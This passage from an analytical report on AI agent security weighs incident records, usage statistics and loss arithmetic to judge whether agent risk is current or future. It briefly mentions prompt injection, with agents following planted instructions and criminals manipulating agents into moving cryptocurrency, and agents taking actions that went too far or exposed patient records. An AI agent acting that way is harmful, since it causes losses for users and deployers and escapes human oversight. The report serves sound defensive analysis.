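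The 2026 figure is just as ambiguous. At the same pace, 11 incidents in seven months would become about 19 in a year, roughly half the 2025 total, even though the number of weekly Codex users alone grew more than fivefold between January and June. Agents may have become safer, but incidents also take time to surface and enter a database, so it is too early to treat the apparent fall as good news.

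Incident reports also leave out most successful defences. For 390 of the 487 records in the registry by Kumar and colleagues, the sources don't establish how safeguards performed. A company has little reason to announce that an approval prompt stopped a bad payment, so incident records can't show how often approval works.

METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies could also estimate the rate of harmful events by reviewing a random sample of sessions under a fixed definition of harm. Five harmful events in a sample of 100,000 sessions, for example, would suggest a rate between about two and 12 per 100,000. Repeating the review each quarter would help distinguish changes in agents'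 safety from growth in their use, provided reviewers remained equally good at spotting harm.

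## Combining the evidence to judge how much agent security matters

Judging how much agent security matters requires both incident records, which show some of the harm agents have done, and usage data, which show some of what they ordinarily do. It also requires dealing with sources that seem to contradict each other, such as the published figures for how much agent activity is software work.

### Why software's share ranges from 4% to 90%

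| Source | Software's share | Unit | Population | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nearly 50% | Tool calls | Customers using Claude through the API | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| OpenRouter | 58% | Tokens | People using many companies' models, for chat as well as agents | May to November 2025 |
| Comet, by the user's job | About 30% | Agentic queries | Desktop users of one browser, without business customers | July to October 2025 |
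| Comet, by task | 3.7% | Agentic queries | The same users | The same months |
| MCP servers | 90% | Downloads | People and programs installing from NPM and PyPI | November 2024 to February 2026 |

The 30% for Comet is based on users' occupations, not on whether they used it for software work, although Stein lists it in a comparison of "task domains". Yang and colleagues found that people in digital technology jobs sent 29.6% of agentic queries, which became 30.4% when Stein converted the job categories to another classification. A programmer's request to find a flight counts towards this figure.

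OpenRouter's 58% is high partly because code takes up a lot of tokens. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, report that programming prompts are three to four times as long as general-purpose ones, and prompts make up over 90% of the tokens in an average request. If programming requests use three times as many tokens as the others, their share of requests is:

(58 ÷ 3) ÷ (58 ÷ 3 + 42) ≈ 32%

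With four times as many tokens, it is 26%. The 58% also includes a lot of ordinary chat. Stein notes that tool calling accounted for only about 15% of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025.

Two accurate studies of the same platform could also easily disagree if their data were collected a few months apart. Aubakirova and colleagues estimated that programming rose from about 11% of tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to over 50% by November, though the 11% is less certain because OpenRouter only began labelling requests consistently in May.

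In November 2025, computer and mathematical work made up 36.0% of use in Claude's chat product and 51.7% of use through the API, according to Stein's table. Both figures cover the same company and month, so the 16-point gap probably comes mostly from who uses each product and for what. The 51.7% also agrees with Anthropic's figure for tool calls, but this is weak confirmation because both describe Anthropic's API traffic.

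The 90% for MCP servers hardly depends on how Stein sorts the work. It becomes 92% when sorted by occupation, and 94% when each download counts once for every tool on the server. The unit matters much more. In this invented example, agents do 1,000 jobs, of which 200 are coding jobs:

| Unit | Coding | Other work | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Tool calls, at 20 per coding job and 5 per other job | 4,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
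| Tokens, if coding calls use three times as many | 12,000 units | 4,000 units | 75% |
| Downloads, if coding agents reinstall a tool for every job and the others rarely do | 200 | 20 | 91% |

All four shares are correct, so the real sources can differ this much without any of them being wrong. The example doesn't prove that units explain the whole gap, though. Companies could help by reporting the same activity in several units, as Johnston and colleagues did with users and tokens.

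The share of tool calls is the most useful of these figures for security. It puts about half of the activity on Anthropic's API outside software, so the 90% figure does not mean that almost all agents write code.

### Irreversible actions with no person involved

Actions that are both irreversible and unsupervised probably matter most. Anthropic didn't publish the share of tool calls that were both, but it can't be higher than the share that were irreversible, which appeared to be 0.8% in its sample. At most 73% of calls had a human involved, so at least 27% had none.

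The overlap can't be larger than the smaller group, and the groups have to overlap only if they add up to more than 100%:

highest possible share = 0.8%, or 8,000 calls per million

lowest possible share = 0, because 0.8% + 27% is less than 100%

If people were involved equally often in reversible and irreversible calls, the two properties would be independent:

0.008 × 0.27 = 0.00216, or 2,160 calls per million

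There are good reasons to doubt independence, and they would move the number in opposite directions. Builders often require approval specifically for actions that can't be undone, which would put the number below 2,160. ChatGPT Agent, for example, asks before sensitive operations.

But people are less involved in complex work. Anthropic found no human involved in 13% of calls on the simplest tasks and 33% of calls on highly complex ones. If those rates applied to irreversible calls, the number made with no human involved would be 1,040 per million if they all came from the simplest tasks and 2,640 if they all came from the most complex. Some agents are meant to send things without anyone's help, such as a cluster in Anthropic's data that sends meeting reminders and has an average autonomy score of 7.6. If agents like that make most of the irreversible calls, the number could be close to 8,000,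 though most of those calls would do little harm.

A more accurate figure for human involvement across all calls would barely narrow the range. If 40% of all calls had no human involved, the independence estimate would rise to 3,200, but the limits would still be 0 and 8,000. The missing measurement is how often irreversible calls have no human involved.

Anthropic's sample should contain about 8,000 irreversible calls, and checking a random 400 of them would give a margin of error of about four percentage points. If 27% of the 400 had no human involved, the range would shrink to roughly 1,800–2,500 per million calls. The margin would be wider if a few customers made most of the calls. Reviewers would also need customers' records to find approvals that Anthropic can't see.

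The review should also record what the person did. The Knight First Amendment Institute's levels of autonomy give an approver a very different role from an observer, but Anthropic's label covers both and can even cover someone who only typed the original request.

All these limits depend on the 0.8% being right. If Claude missed half the irreversible calls, the upper limit would be 16,000 per million.

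### Why average actions are a poor guide to losses

The 0.8% of actions that are irreversible can account for most of the damage. Suppose agents take a million actions, and reversible and irreversible actions both fail one time in 1,000. If a reversible failure costs $10 and an irreversible one costs $10,000, the 992 reversible failures cost $9,920 in total, while the 8 irreversible ones cost $80,000. The costs per failure are assumptions, since no one has measured the real ones.

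reversible: 992,000 ÷ 1,000 × $10 = $9,920

irreversible: 8,000 ÷ 1,000 × $10,000 = $80,000

irreversible share of losses = $80,000 ÷ $89,920 ≈ 89%

The typical failure costs $10, but the average is about $90. A company that reviewed a random 100 of its 1,000 failures would have about a 43% chance of finding no irreversible ones, in which case it could conclude that its agents' mistakes are cheap.

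The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Total loss | Irreversible share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $89,920 | 89% |
| An irreversible failure costs $1,000 | $17,920 | 45% |
| An irreversible failure costs $100 | $10,720 | 7% |
| Only 0.3% of actions are irreversible | $39,970 | 75% |
| Irreversible actions fail a tenth as often, because people check them | $17,920 | 45% |
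| Irreversible actions fail five times as often, because attackers aim for them | $409,920 | 98% |

If reversible and irreversible actions fail at the same rate, irreversible actions cause more than half of the damage when their failures are over 124 times as damaging as those of reversible actions. A difference that large seems plausible if the irreversible action deletes a customer database and the reversible one breaks a test, but not if the irreversible action is sending a meeting reminder.

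Reversible actions can also be expensive. An agent might leak a trade secret through a web request that looks like ordinary reading, and a label based on the action alone could easily miss the leak. If one in 10,000 failures labeled reversible cost an extra $1 million, they would add $99,200 to the expected loss and reduce the irreversible share to 42%. Security teams therefore can't protect against only the irreversible 0.8%.

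The expected loss from irreversible actions also depends heavily on how often a person is involved in them, which has not been measured. If people catch nine in ten of the bad ones when they are involved, the expected loss is $8,000 with a person involved in every irreversible action, about $27,000 with people involved as often as in other actions, and $80,000 with no one involved in any. Nine in ten may be optimistic, because people in Yan's experiment approved most of the actions that went too far.

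### The argument that agent security is already important

The argument has four premises:

1. Agents already take a very large number of actions.
2. Some of those actions can do serious harm.
3. Mistakes and attackers can make agents take harmful actions.
4. Current safeguards don't reliably stop them.

If all four are true, agents are probably already causing losses that better security would prevent.

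There is good evidence that people use agents heavily. Monthly downloads of MCP servers rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, according to Stein. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Downloads and hours don't measure dangerous actions, but even a small share of dangerous actions can add up to a large number. If agents made 100 million tool calls a day, for example, and 0.8% were irreversible, that would be 800,000 irreversible calls a day.

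Serious harm has also already occurred. Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and others in which agents' mistakes exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. However, a few cases can't establish how often such harm happens.

The evidence on attacks is mixed. Anthropic describes agents as targets for prompt injection and warns that less human oversight gives them more room to misread what users want. In tests, models sometimes follow planted instructions. But most injections researchers have found on public websites were harmless, and confirmed victims are rare. Those who argue that agent security matters can reply that victims may not notice attacks, and that agents also do harm by accident.

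Staufer and colleagues rate Comet at the highest level of autonomy in their index, and they found no documented sandboxing or other containment for it beyond measures against prompt injection. But Pan and colleagues found in interviews that many builders restrict what their agents can do, and a read-only agent with no access to private data or the outside world doesn't need much protection. So the fourth premise is true of some products and probably false of others.

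### The argument that it is mainly a future problem

The opposing argument accepts that agents are vulnerable but holds that most of the losses are still to come:

1. Most agent actions today are low-risk, and people are usually involved.
2. Agents rarely do the work in which mistakes cost most.
3. Attackers have caused little confirmed damage.
4. Organisations will have time to add safeguards before agents take on riskier work.

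Anthropic's data support the claim about low risk. The company says agents work in risky domains "but not yet at scale". In the same study, it also warns that reassuring averages can hide the riskiest deployments, and the example above shows that losses can be large even when the average risk is low.

The public evidence fits the claim that agents rarely do high-stakes work. At most 9% of firms in the British regulators' survey use agents for sensitive activities such as payments, or plan to within a year. Stein found public tools for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones, but relatively few official servers for high-stakes work. Firms may have riskier tools that they don't publish, so Stein treats the public ones as a minimum. Shops may also struggle to count agents' purchases, because agents don't always identify themselves. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action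 because its Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent.

Confirmed damage from attacks is small compared with the number of actions agents take. This is the best evidence that today's losses are limited. It is weaker evidence about next year's losses, because criminals have more reason to develop an attack once many agents can move money or read valuable mail.

The least certain premise is about whether there will be time to add safeguards. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test and review. In law, medicine and finance, checking an agent's work can take a lot of effort, which could slow adoption and give organisations longer to prepare.

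There are three good replies. First, use can change within weeks, as it did when OpenAI's business teams adopted Codex. Second, exposure can grow without better models. Anthropic found that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, and a user can turn off approval prompts in seconds. Third, access that employees grant today may still be active when the agents become more capable.

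The strength of each argument depends on the kind of work. Coding agents are already heavily used, have access to valuable systems and have been involved in documented accidents, so their security matters now. For payments and medical records, the public evidence fits the "future problem" view better. But private deployments are hardest to see in these fields, so that evidence deserves less confidence.

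People who agree on all this can still disagree about how much harm waiting does. It does little if a company can later add an approval step in an afternoon, but a lot if the company first has to find thousands of old access tokens and rebuild the workflows that rely on them.

### When many agents share a model

Both arguments change if many agents can fail at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, for an average of ten failures a year. If the agents fail independently, a year with more than 25 failures would be extremely rare. If they all use the same model and fail only when it does, then on average all 1,000 fail in one year out of 100 and none fail in the other 99.

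In the second case, a good record is weak evidence of safety, because the chance of no failures in three years would be 97%. This weakens the premise that little confirmed damage means little danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is high, since agents with no shared flaw would also have a good record.

Simultaneous failures can also do more harm than the same number spread over a decade. If one bank's agent stops working, customers can use another bank, but not if every bank has the same problem. Stein describes a possible "agent bank run", in which many financial agents withdraw money at the same time, but says that structural risks of this kind are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised.

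Agents that share a model can still differ in how much damage they can do. If only 5% of the 1,000 agents in the example have tools that can do serious damage, a flaw in the model would cause 50 serious failures instead of 1,000. Companies may also use different versions of the model or update at different times. Once the developer finds the flaw, it may be able to fix the model for everyone at once, which would be harder with 1,000 separate flaws.

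Some regulators already monitor how much critical organisations depend on a few models. Stein suggests also tracking which tools those organisations give their agents. Knowing the model version would also help, because a bad update could affect every agent that installs it on the same day.

### A checklist for new claims

These questions apply to any new figure about agent deployment. The answers are for Anthropic's figure that 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard.

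| Question | Answer for the 80% |
|---|---|
| Who produced the figure, and what do they gain from it? | Anthropic, which sells access to the models it studied |
| What counts as an agent? | Any AI system with tools that let it take actions |
| What is the unit? | Tool calls, so agents that make many calls count for more |
| Whom does it leave out? | Agents that run on other companies' models |
| When was it true, and does it cover live use? | Late 2025 to early 2026, with tests mixed in |
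| What can the agents read, change and undo, and can outsiders put text in front of them? | The figure doesn't show this |
| What does the key term mean? | "Safeguard" includes both restricted permissions and human approval |
| How did anyone check it? | Claude assigned the labels, and researchers compared them with internal data where possible but couldn't read customers' data |

The 80% figure is a share of calls, so it does not mean that 80% of agents have a safeguard or that 80% are safe.

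The figure indicates that, around the start of 2026, about four in five tool calls on Anthropic's API came from agents with some visible safeguard. Some of the remaining calls may have had protection that Anthropic couldn't see, and some may not have needed any.
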